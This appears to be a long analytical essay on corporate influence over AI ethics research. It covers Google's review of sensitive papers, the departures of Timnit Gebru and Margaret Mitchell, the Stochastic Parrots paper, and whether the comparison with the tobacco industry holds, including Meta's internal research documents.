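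In 2020 Google added another review for research on "sensitive topics", which Reuters described in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Insurance Journal, 2020). Three employees said the policy began in June. It asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The dozens of listed topics included China, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion and recommendation systems. The list also included bias in Google's own services, where the company's conflict of interest was most obvious. According to an internal web page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

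Google had been nervous about such work before. Its first paper on fairness in machine learning, published in 2016, was delayed for months while managers debated whether the company should discuss discrimination by software at all. Mitchell's first paper at Google was about detecting smiles equally well on people of different races and genders. She chose smiles partly because people think of them as positive, but she still had to attend several rounds of meetings with lawyers. The 2020 policy made this caution a formal procedure. Because the consultation came before the research, it could also discourage a project before there was a draft to leak.

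### Three edited papers

Reuters found three AI papers from 2020 whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. One was about recommendation systems, which choose the videos or posts each user sees. A draft warned that these systems could promote "disinformation", unfair results and "political polarization", and mentioned YouTube, which Google owns. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges."

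The authors then removed every reference to Google's products. The draft had expressed concerns, but the published version said that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also did not credit Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine. The manager had asked for a change of tone, but the edit replaced a warning about harm with a statement about benefits. This hid the authors' concerns without making the paper false, since both statements could be true of the same software.

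The edit to a paper on understanding foreign languages was smaller. According to one source, company reviewers asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The published version says that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that their method included fixing inaccurate translations, but it does not explicitly link the two.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" was the most heavily edited of the three. It showed that a language model can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page from a Harry Potter book. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the paper. A draft explained how such leaks might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, but the authors removed this explanation after the company's reviews.

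In February 2021, Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by the company's lawyers. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), which carried Reuters' reporting, his email said the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required him and his co-authors to delete both references to Google's technology and the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no objection to the topic and that its lawyers had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms.

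That explanation is plausible for a word such as "breach", which has a legal meaning, and for a claim about copyright infringement. It does not explain why the reviewers wanted "dangers" changed to "risks" or references to Google's technology removed. Google still published the paper with its main finding, that language models can leak personal data. In the three known cases, the reviewers mostly changed how alarming a paper sounded and how closely readers would connect the problem with Google. Deleting the finding about copyrighted text was more serious because it removed a research result.

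Nobody outside Google knows how common such edits were. Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of research, said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three papers Reuters identified are a small share of that, but Reuters could find only cases that somebody was willing to reveal. Tobacco lawyers had chosen which outside projects to fund, whereas Google's lawyers were editing sentences by the company's own scientists. In both cases, readers of the published work could not see what the lawyers had done.

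### The paper on large language models

Gebru's dispute with Google was about the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Reuters could not determine whether it went through the "sensitive topics" review. The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru asked University of Washington linguist Emily Bender whether she had written about the ethics of large language models, AI systems that learn to predict words from huge amounts of text and can then write fluently. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google colleagues.

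*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviewed existing research and reported no new experiments. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and the title compares language models to parrots because the authors thought the models repeat patterns of words without knowing what they mean. A draft reached reporters within days of Gebru's departure, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarised four criticisms it made.

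"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the carbon emissions from training language models. It cited a 2019 estimate that training one model with an automated search for the best design would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five average American cars over their lifetimes. The same researchers had estimated that training BERT, a Google model, emitted about 650 kilograms, nearly as much as one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. The paper argued that wealthy organisations gain most from these models, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.

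They also objected to the training data. Developers collect so much text from the internet that they cannot check it for racist or sexist language, and people with little internet access hardly appear in it. In the published version, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men. A model trained on old text may also miss changes in language that social movements have brought about. Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers collect no more data than they can document.

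The authors also argued that large language models were diverting research effort. They said these models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, so work on making them bigger took time away from methods that might achieve understanding or that needed only small, carefully chosen datasets.

Finally, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that people would mistake fluent text for meaningful text. Someone could use a model to mass-produce misinformation, and its errors could mislead honest users. The paper cited a 2017 case in which police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

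The concerns about energy, undocumented data and misleading text still apply to today's much larger models. The argument that scaling up language models was the wrong direction for research looks weak now that later models write complex software and prove difficult mathematical theorems.

### From approval to departure

Gebru told Google's communications department about the project, and in October she described it to Dean, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". According to Vice, she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day. The authors sent it to FAccT, which Gebru had helped to found.

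A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the paper unacceptable. The authors had to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

Gebru asked who had objected and why. Kacholia gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document listing objections to the paper, and told him to read it aloud to her but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the document said that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak. It also claimed that Google had "engineered" all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. It contained no requests for specific edits.

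Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply that asked how she could revise the paper. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia answered on the Monday by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave Google once she had made sure her team would not be too disrupted.

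Gebru sent the other email to an internal mailing list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that included her team. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that only about 14% of the organisation's new hires that year were women, compared with 39% of Bengio's, and that leaders faced no consequences for such figures. She presented the order to withdraw her paper as another example of how Google silenced "marginalized voices", and suggested seeking outside pressure on the company.

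Kacholia replied the next day, 2 December. She wrote that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She described parts of the message to the mailing list as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru lost access to her work account and announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

### Google's account and Gebru's

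Dean gave the company's version in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. Gebru's colleagues answered it in an open letter and on social media.

| Question | Google's account | Account of Gebru and her colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How did she leave? | She resigned by saying she would go unless Google met her conditions | Google fired her |
| Was the paper late? | The authors gave one day's notice, and the rules required two weeks | Late submission was normal, and Google had approved the paper |
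| Was it good enough? | It ignored research on efficiency and on reducing bias | It had 128 references, and Google did not normally check literature reviews |
| Did the authors get feedback? | They learned why the paper had failed | They got nothing in writing and no chance to revise |

Both sides left something out of their accounts of Gebru's departure. VentureBeat reported that Gebru and Mitchell said Gebru had never offered to resign, but her email to Kacholia said she would leave if Google refused her conditions. Dean's email did not mention that Google had chosen the date and had given her conduct as a reason for the hurry. Vice reported that California law treats workers as fired if they give notice for a later date and the employer ends their employment at once. Gebru had offered to agree on a date but had not yet named one, so her case may not fit that description exactly. In ordinary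 language, though, an employee who expects to stay for a while and loses her job overnight has been dismissed.

Google's rule on the timing of reviews supported Dean, but the company seems to have seldom enforced it. In their letter, the colleagues used data from Google's own review system to show that most approvals came just before a deadline and that 41% came after it. Gebru also wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates.

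The dispute over quality is harder to judge. The draft mentioned work on making models smaller and on measuring their bias, according to MIT Technology Review. Dean complained that it left out research showing much greater efficiency and research on reducing bias, so both descriptions could be accurate. He later told staff that some of the draft's environmental data were "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru answered that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source. The published version still includes the 284-tonne figure.

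Even if Dean was right, missing references do not explain why Google ordered the authors to withdraw the paper without letting them try to fix it. Authors normally deal with missing references by adding them, and the final version was not due at the conference for more than a month. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

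### Was it about the paper?

Google had a commercial reason to dislike the paper. In 2017, Google researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The company's own language model, BERT, helped run its search engine, which brought in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, adds that BERT ran best on chips that only Google's cloud customers could use. A Google employee with experience of paper reviews told Simonite that resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising.

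But other companies published similar criticism of their own products. As Kahn points out, OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, its only commercial product at the time, had a long section on bias and environmental harm. An academic who read the Stochastic Parrots paper before publication called it "middle of the road", and Mitchell had expected readers to find it boring. Google evidently did not forbid criticism of language models, since it published Carlini's paper on leaks from them two weeks after Gebru left, though the uproar over her departure may have made the company more reluctant to block that paper.

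The main difference between the cases may have been Gebru's relationship with Google's managers. Two months after she arrived, she took part in a walkout over the company's treatment of women. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document saying that Google's research teams used women as "punching bags". She and another woman had also warned Dean that a male researcher at Google had faced earlier accusations of sexual harassment. The man's lawyers later sent Google a letter accusing the two women of defaming him. The women hired their own lawyers, who told Google it had a duty to represent them. Google said managers did not share their criticisms of the paper more openly partly because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. Other researchers there said they could usually work through managers' objections to a paper, but Gebru got little opportunity to do so.

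Some people at Google suspected that other teams working on responsible AI felt Gebru was intruding on their subject. Those teams had closer links to the product groups, and two of them attended a meeting of 40 employees about the future of language models in September 2020, to which nobody from Gebru's team was invited.

The withdrawal order and the dismissal were separate decisions. Kacholia gave the order before Gebru wrote to the mailing list, so that email cannot have caused it. All the stated objections were to the paper, although older disputes may have made managers less willing to negotiate. The dismissal came after both of Gebru's emails, and Google's message cited the one about diversity. If she had quietly removed the names from the paper, she would probably have kept her job, at least for a time.

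Gebru's research and her complaints about discrimination are hard to separate, because they often concerned the same thing. In the summer of 2020, a male colleague praised a new text-generating system on an internal mailing list, and Gebru replied with a warning that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. Other researchers continued the discussion without mentioning her comment. She objected, and the exchange became an argument about racism and sexism at work. Gebru told MIT Technology Review, "I don't think the end result was just about this paper."

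### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had led to Gebru's dismissal. To look for evidence, she wrote a script to collect notes she had kept in her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. On 20 January 2021 Google suspended her access and said that she had triggered an internal security system. It fired her on 19 February.

Google said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" of confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*). Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. When Google suspended her access earlier, her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, said it was concerned that the company was retaliating (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires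 another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

The two sides disagree mainly about motive. In her statement, Mitchell explained why she collected the material and did not deny collecting it. Companies have ordinary reasons to forbid employees to copy confidential files, and Google had fired four other people for breaking its data security rules about a year earlier. But those firings also happened during a conflict with employee activists, so they could support either side's account. Outsiders cannot judge whether Google singled Mitchell out without knowing which files she moved and how it treated other employees who did the same, and Google has not published either.

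Mitchell had helped write the paper at issue in Gebru's case, but unlike Gebru, she did not lose her job during a dispute over withdrawing a paper. Her dismissal is evidence of how Google treated a critic of its personnel decisions, but it shows little about prepublication review.

### Protests and policy changes

By mid-December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a letter condemning "unprecedented research censorship". The remaining members of the Ethical AI team wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and a change of management. According to Fortune (2020), they wrote of Kacholia, "We have lost trust in her as a leader." David Baker, a director, resigned over Gebru's treatment after 16 years at Google. Bengio resigned in April 2021, after a reorganisation had taken the team away from him. Grant,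 Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that his farewell email did not mention the dispute.

Some computer scientists outside the company refused to review Google's papers for conferences, which depend on volunteer reviewers. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. When he applied for it, he had regarded Gebru and Mitchell's team as a good example of what researchers inside a company could do.

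Google announced most of its response in February 2021. It put ten teams, including what was left of Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents. It said it would tie executives' pay partly to diversity, which addressed Gebru's complaint that leaders faced no consequences for a lack of it. It finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure on the same day it fired Mitchell, but did not release the findings. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity".

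He also conceded at a staff meeting that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". Managers promised new rules by the middle of the year. A questionnaire would assess each project's risks, and most papers would need no extra vetting. The new rules were meant to be clearer, but not necessarily looser. A source at Google told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Researchers could now find out earlier whether the company would object, but product teams would have more say over research on their own products.

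Some critics of the process stayed at Google, including Carlini, who remained for another four years after his complaint. When he left for a competitor, Anthropic, in 2025, he wrote in *Career Update* that Google Brain had been by far the best place to do research in an open environment when he joined in 2018, but that a lot had changed since.

### Employees and university researchers

The Stochastic Parrots paper was published at FAccT in March 2021 with four listed authors, down from seven. Bender and her student, Angelina McMillan-Major, used their own names and their University of Washington affiliation. Gebru, who no longer worked for Google, listed her affiliation as Black in AI, a non-profit she had co-founded. Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and said through a lawyer that her name had been removed because of a company order. The other three Google researchers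 were not listed. Bender (2021) credited them as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in slides for a talk that September.

Google could order its employees' names removed from the paper, but it could not stop Bender, a tenured professor, from publishing it. She also gave the draft to a reporter, asking that the Google staff remain anonymous because she feared repercussions for them. If all seven authors had worked for Google, the order would have left nobody to publish the paper.

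A professor with a Google grant would have been in much the same position as Bender. She might choose projects to avoid losing the next grant, but Google could not fire her or order her to withdraw a paper. The case is therefore weak evidence about how company grants affect university research. It is more relevant to papers that academics write with company staff, which are common in AI, because the company may have to approve the text before any author can publish it.

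Employers do not always use this power. Gebru was working for Microsoft in 2018 when she and Buolamwini published their study of face analysis, which found serious errors in a Microsoft product, and she had given her managers little warning. A product manager asked her some questions, and the laboratory then put a *New York Times* article about the study on its home page. Microsoft was known for keeping its research division fairly separate from the rest of its business. According to Gebru, the objections to her paper at Google came from product leaders.

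## Where the tobacco comparison holds and where it fails

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* lists Gebru's dismissal alongside asbestos companies' silence about lung disease among their workers and Exxon's undisclosed climate research of the late 1970s. In each case, a company had power over research that could hurt its business. But Exxon and the asbestos companies kept their own findings secret, while Gebru's paper reviewed research that was already public and was presented at a conference three months after she left Google. Comparisons with tobacco also hold in some respects and fail in others, and they are easier to judge when the argument is spelled out.

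### The argument and its two versions

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology companies, like tobacco companies, stand to lose money if research shows that their products do harm.
2. They use many of the same methods to influence research, such as choosing which academics to fund.
3. Those methods distorted research on tobacco.
4. Company money has therefore probably distorted AI ethics research too.

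The comparison is weakest in its use of the word "methods", which covers very different practices. The Council for Tobacco Research's ordinary grants paid for a lot of sound work on other subjects. The worst distortions came from lawyers who chose and helped design projects, companies that withheld results, and a consultant who put his name to a study that others had run. If technology companies have copied only the ordinary grants, we should expect them to gain a better reputation and some questions to go unstudied, but we would have much less reason to expect false findings.

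People also use the comparison to make two different claims. The weaker claim is that technology companies have the same incentives as tobacco companies, so their funding should be treated with the same caution. The stronger claim is that technology companies knowingly corrupt the science, as tobacco companies did.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak version of the comparison, that a funder's interest in the result is a reason for some doubt. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google relied on it in 2017, when it questioned the list of Google-funded papers because a competitor had funded the group behind the list. The philosopher Victor Kumar, a critic of the comparison, also accepts the weak version. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), he writes that a study finding no link between chatbots and teenage depression would lose some credibility if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had funded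 the researchers. He would want confirmation from someone else, but would not conclude that the study was wrong.

The strong version of the comparison is about what executives knew and wanted, so counting papers and grants cannot establish it. Abdalla and Abdalla argue for an intermediate version, in which company money skews research whether or not anyone intends it to. The best direct evidence for this claim, the fourth step of the argument, comes from social media research, where company ties are more common in some topics than in others. Nobody has yet shown a comparable difference in the conclusions of AI ethics papers.

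### How far the methods match

Some of the tobacco industry's rougher methods have partial counterparts in the tech industry. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with politicians to block federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the tobacco industry. Notes on *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* mention legal threats against the NYU Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A legal threat can stop a project as surely as losing a grant can, though the people who receive the threat at least know about it.

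Companies can also influence a study's result through its design. X, then called Twitter, tested whether user-written notes could slow the spread of misleading posts. It measured how much sharing fell after a note appeared. But most sharing happens before a note appears, and sharing declines over time anyway, so the study made the notes look more effective than they were. Later research could not detect any effect on the total spread of misinformation.

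Statistical thresholds are a second example. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. Researchers on the 2020 election project used a stricter standard. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. Under the 0.1 threshold, the result would have counted as evidence that Facebook affected how people voted.

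The contrast is poor evidence of manipulation. Researchers who test many outcomes should correct for the number of tests, and academics had the final say over the election papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that neither the company nor its researchers had the authority to restrict the findings. Tobacco lawyers had much more control over the special projects.

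Tobacco companies secretly ran the Japanese study of passive smoking, but nobody has documented a technology company doing the same with a university study of AI ethics. In the nearest known case, Google helped with the interview questions for Michael Carrier's copyright study, but Carrier disclosed the company's support.

### Differences between the industries

| | Tobacco | Big Tech |
|---|---|---|
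| Intent | Company files show a plan to influence research | Documents show it for some policy papers, but not for most research grants |
| Knowledge of harm | Companies privately accepted the link with cancer and publicly disputed it | Companies' own studies found some harms from social media, while AI labs publicly warn of some risks |
| Measuring the harm | Deaths from particular diseases | Often spread across a society, or dependent on how customers use the product |
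| Benefits of the product | Small | Large, by most accounts |
| Dependence on company data | Low | High, especially for social media and unreleased AI models |
| Company-funded share of research | Authors with industry ties wrote 29% of 106 reviews on passive smoking | 9% of papers at ten AI conferences in 2022 named company funding |

The two percentages in the last row measure different things. In the four departments that Abdalla and Abdalla studied, at least 39% of the professors who had published on AI ethics had received company money at some point. The figures can't show which industry paid for more of the research on its own harms, but public money supported a great deal of it in both cases.

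AI labs also differ from tobacco companies in what they say about their products. According to the California Attorney General's 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Cigarette makers did not warn the public about lung cancer in the 1950s. Kumar suggests a self-interested reason for the difference: funding research on whether AI could threaten human survival may help companies by making the technology seem enormously powerful. But these warnings also give governments a reason to regulate, which tobacco companies were trying to avoid. A company can still be frank about cyberattacks while keeping quiet about a harm that would damage its business more.

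Harm from Big Tech is harder to measure than harm from tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is much easier to point to a person's death than to show that Facebook's recommendations damage democracy. Proving harm is harder still when the company only supplies a tool, such as face recognition software that police officers then use. Expert reviews can also reach different conclusions, as the World Happiness Report (2026) found when it examined three prominent reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. The three reports cited similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources.

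Uncertainty about the harms of AI weakens the strong version of the tobacco comparison, because a company cannot hide a harm it has not established. But this uncertainty also makes company money more influential. Tobacco companies had to manufacture a controversy over evidence they privately accepted, whereas AI ethics researchers already disagree about methods and findings, so a company only has to fund the side it prefers.

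Technology has benefits that make favourable findings about it more plausible than favourable findings about tobacco. Passive smoking causes disease, so a review that found it harmless was wrong, whoever had paid for it. But a company-funded study that finds an AI system helps doctors may well be right. Readers therefore can't treat a favourable result alone as a sign of bias, and need to compare it with independent work on the same question.

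The tobacco comparison understates the control technology companies have over access to data. Epidemiologists could ask people whether they smoked and then record who fell ill without needing anything from Philip Morris. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* likens the position of technology researchers to that of climate researchers in a world where only oil companies held data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. Abdalla and Abdalla add that academics must often accept a conflict of interest to get access to the technology companies' systems they want to study.

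### The choice of tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco because they could use its well-documented history to work out what to look for, and because they wanted to draw on readers' "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. Colleagues who read early drafts had been defensive. Many could not see how funding would affect the direction of research, and believed that peer review would catch any problem. Abdalla and Abdalla found that these readers engaged more critically with the argument once they had thought about tobacco.

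The tobacco comparison is a fair test of consistency. Medical journals had peer review throughout the tobacco industry's campaign, but public health researchers did not consider it a sufficient safeguard. Anyone who thinks peer review is sufficient in computer science should be able to explain why the two fields differ.

The comparison is less fair as a way to persuade. Tobacco money disgusts people largely because the companies lied about a product that killed millions. A reader who carries that disgust over to Google will tend to assume that Google is lying too, although Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intent to influence academics. Their title makes this worse because "Grey Hoodie" alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert plan to recruit scientists. They say the name refers to "the buying out of technical academics", which is hard to reconcile with their view that most academics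 are well-intentioned.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" opens by imagining a conference of more than 10,000 health policy researchers, largely funded by tobacco companies, and says this is "exactly what is happening" in machine learning. The comparison is flawed because most people at a machine learning conference are there to improve the technology. The nearest tobacco equivalent would be a meeting of scientists who develop cigarettes, which people would expect manufacturers to fund. A conference on the social effects of AI, such as FAccT, is a much closer match for the imagined health policy conference.

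The drug industry is a better comparison for most purposes. Its products are useful, it holds much of the data on their harms, and the effect of its funding on research is well measured and milder than tobacco's. People who want to know who paid for a drug trial already accept the weak version of the comparison, without having to believe that drug companies are like cigarette makers. Tobacco better shows how far a company might go and how long outsiders might take to find out.

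### Kumar and Callender

The comparison moved from computer science to philosophy in the summer of 2026, when philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender circulated an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties. O'Connor told *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the previous five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). Their accompanying post, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), argued that philosophers should start to worry about the "tobacco strategy" in their own discipline.

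Kumar agrees with the request for disclosure but objects to the comparison. He accepts that money can distort philosophy even though readers can check an argument for themselves. A philosopher with industry ties may neglect some questions, or answer a strong objection in a couple of sentences. But he thinks the field is biased in the other direction. Its literature is overwhelmingly about problems such as biased algorithms, surveillance, manipulation, unemployment and the loss of skills. He writes that a "few industry-funded enthusiasts" keep this imbalance from being worse.

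Kumar blames the imbalance partly on career incentives. He draws on Peter Königs, who argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (Königs, 2025) that the way the discipline is organised pressures researchers to portray AI critically. Kumar says that journals are more likely to accept articles that attack AI than ones that praise it, and that grants go to philosophers who can identify ethical problems. Academics also have personal reasons to resent a technology that writes their students' essays and may lower their status.

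Kumar thinks foundations do more harm than companies. His example is the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities and decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He cites a report in *The Atlantic* in which academics described twisting their research to fit that priority. By his own standard, readers should know that a grant from the John Templeton Foundation and a research consortium supported his essay. He disclosed this and says he has taken no money from AI companies.

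Callender replied in the comments under the post that the tobacco strategy works even when biased research is in the minority. Public and non-profit bodies had paid for most of the research that established the link between smoking and lung cancer. A handful of scientists, including the physicist Fred Singer, had a large effect on climate change denial. The biased research mattered because industries then used it in Congress, in local hearings and in the press.

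The reviews of passive smoking that Barnes and Bero examined support him. Authors with industry ties wrote fewer than a third of them, but including those reviews raised the share that found no harm from 13% to 37%, enough for a company to present the matter as an open question.

Kumar replied that he had been responding to the idea that companies were flooding the field, which he thought was a reasonable reading of the post. On distortion more generally, he repeated that professional and social incentives matter more and push the other way. Both could be right, because by then they were partly talking about different things. Kumar was describing the balance of the literature, while Callender was describing how companies can use a small part of it.

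Even if both biases exist, they do not simply cancel out. Suppose career incentives lead philosophers to exaggerate AI's environmental harm, while company money leads others to play down its use in surveillance. The literature may look balanced overall and still be wrong about both subjects.

#### Whether the comparison invites suppression

Kumar also worries about what follows disclosure. He argues that people want scientists who work for Philip Morris to stop, not merely to add a note to their papers. If AI companies really resemble tobacco companies, philosophers may try to ban industry-funded work or shun those who do it.

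Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, raised a similar question about the letter. The letter had described disclosure as a first step and "likely not the last", and its examples from other fields included journals that refused to review tobacco-funded papers. Callender answered that the letter called for transparency, not "disassociation", though he thinks disassociation is justified in special cases such as public health and tobacco. Other measures fall between transparency and disassociation. The University of California, for example, still allows researchers to take tobacco money but subjects it to special review.

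Kumar then asked whether Callender thought AI companies less harmful than tobacco or oil companies and, if not, why he did not favour disassociation. Callender did not reply to this in the thread, but the two versions of the comparison suggest an answer. A shared incentive is enough to justify disclosure, since readers can use the information whether or not the company has done anything wrong. A ban needs stronger grounds, such as evidence of deliberate deception or a product with so little value that almost nothing would be lost without the research. Kumar's worry therefore applies mainly to people who hold the strong version. The worry has some basis, because a comparison chosen for its emotional force may lead readers to the strong version without the evidence for it.

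### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Kumar lists the field's most popular topics but does not count how many papers reach each conclusion. Researchers could take a random sample of AI ethics papers, hide the authors' names and funding, and have several people rate each conclusion. The ratings could then be compared between authors with company money, foundation money and neither. Journals could also check whether articles that defend AI are rejected more often than equally good articles that criticise it, which would test Königs's explanation directly.

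The ratings would have to separate criticism of AI from conclusions that would cost a company money. A paper that finds bias in hiring software and recommends better training data is critical of AI, but the company can keep selling the software. Tobacco companies likewise willingly funded research on the dangers of stress. If most critical AI ethics papers recommend changes that companies can easily make, Kumar's imbalance would be much less inconvenient for the industry than it looks.

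Counting negative papers could not by itself show that the field is too negative. By 1990 most independent research on smoking was negative, and it was right. Kumar concedes that how much criticism is appropriate depends on how harmful AI turns out to be. Researchers could partly address this problem by checking whether authors with company ties made more accurate predictions than their critics did about matters such as job losses or energy use.

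Callender's claim needs evidence about influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as others, including in policy documents. If about half the papers have ties, they receive about two-thirds of the total attention. If only a tenth of the papers in a field had ties, the same advantage would give them 18%. For a small minority to have the effect Callender describes, companies would have to promote its work selectively to decision-makers. Researchers could look for such promotion in legislative testimony, lobbyists' emails and the sources that regulators cite, as the Google Transparency Project did for a few antitrust papers.

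### What internal documents have shown so far

None of these studies could establish the strong version, because a company may make the same payment whether it admires a scientist's work or expects her to confuse regulators. With tobacco, outsiders could tell the difference only because they read the companies' memos. The 1998 settlement required the companies to put those memos on public websites, as UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A trial on its own usually makes public only the files that the parties use.

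The nearest technology equivalent comes from lawsuits over social media and young people, in which school districts, states and individuals accuse Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap of designing addictive products. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, has collected documents from these cases on a website, including several about research.

The most damaging allegations involve Project Mercury, a Meta study of how its products affected users. According to The Express Tribune (2025), a court filing alleges that Meta stopped the work and did not publish its negative findings, although staff privately told Nick Clegg that the conclusions were valid. Firstpost reports that one employee feared a leak would invite comparison with cigarette makers, which had known their product was harmful and kept "that info to themselves". Meta says it ended the project because the method did not meet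 its standards, according to Analytics Insight's *School Districts Accuse Meta of Suppressing Study*. If the allegation is true, the tobacco comparison fits Meta's treatment of its own research quite well, but it would not show how Meta treats the academics it funds.

In 2018 Facebook employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplaying videos. *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the employees suggested bringing in outside researchers to add expertise and credibility. One candidate was Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, but employees worried that he might recommend changes the product teams would not accept. A separate document on communications listed the chance to "preempt any regulations" as a consideration.

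In 1953, John W. Hill saw similar advantages in outside scientists. But the Facebook employees also wanted to find and fix harmful features, and the company never carried out the audit. Meta told Duffy that it had done other research on the subject. In 2019 it published a survey of 20,000 users, which found that about 3% of those in the United States had problems controlling their use.

In September 2021, a day after *The Wall Street Journal* published leaked findings about Instagram and teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that he was considering a change in Meta's "approach to research and analytics around social issues", according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes his remark that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this". Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails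 Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research* reports that executives discussed disbanding some research teams but preferred to centralise access to sensitive studies, and that Meta says it remains committed to transparent research. A company that stops studying harm will have fewer incriminating documents, so a lack of them would not prove that its products were safe.

TikTok's files do mention sponsorship, but of a parents' organisation, the National PTA. After TikTok began sponsoring it, company officials wrote that the PTA's chief executive would "do press statements for us", according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025). TikTok got the kind of endorsement that tobacco companies got from universities, but the PTA was not producing research.

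Meta has also tried to keep some documents out of these cases by invoking attorney-client privilege, as tobacco companies did. Beasley Allen's *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents* reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., refused for a second time to let Meta take back files it had already handed over. Beasley Allen represents the plaintiffs, so it has an interest in how readers see the ruling.

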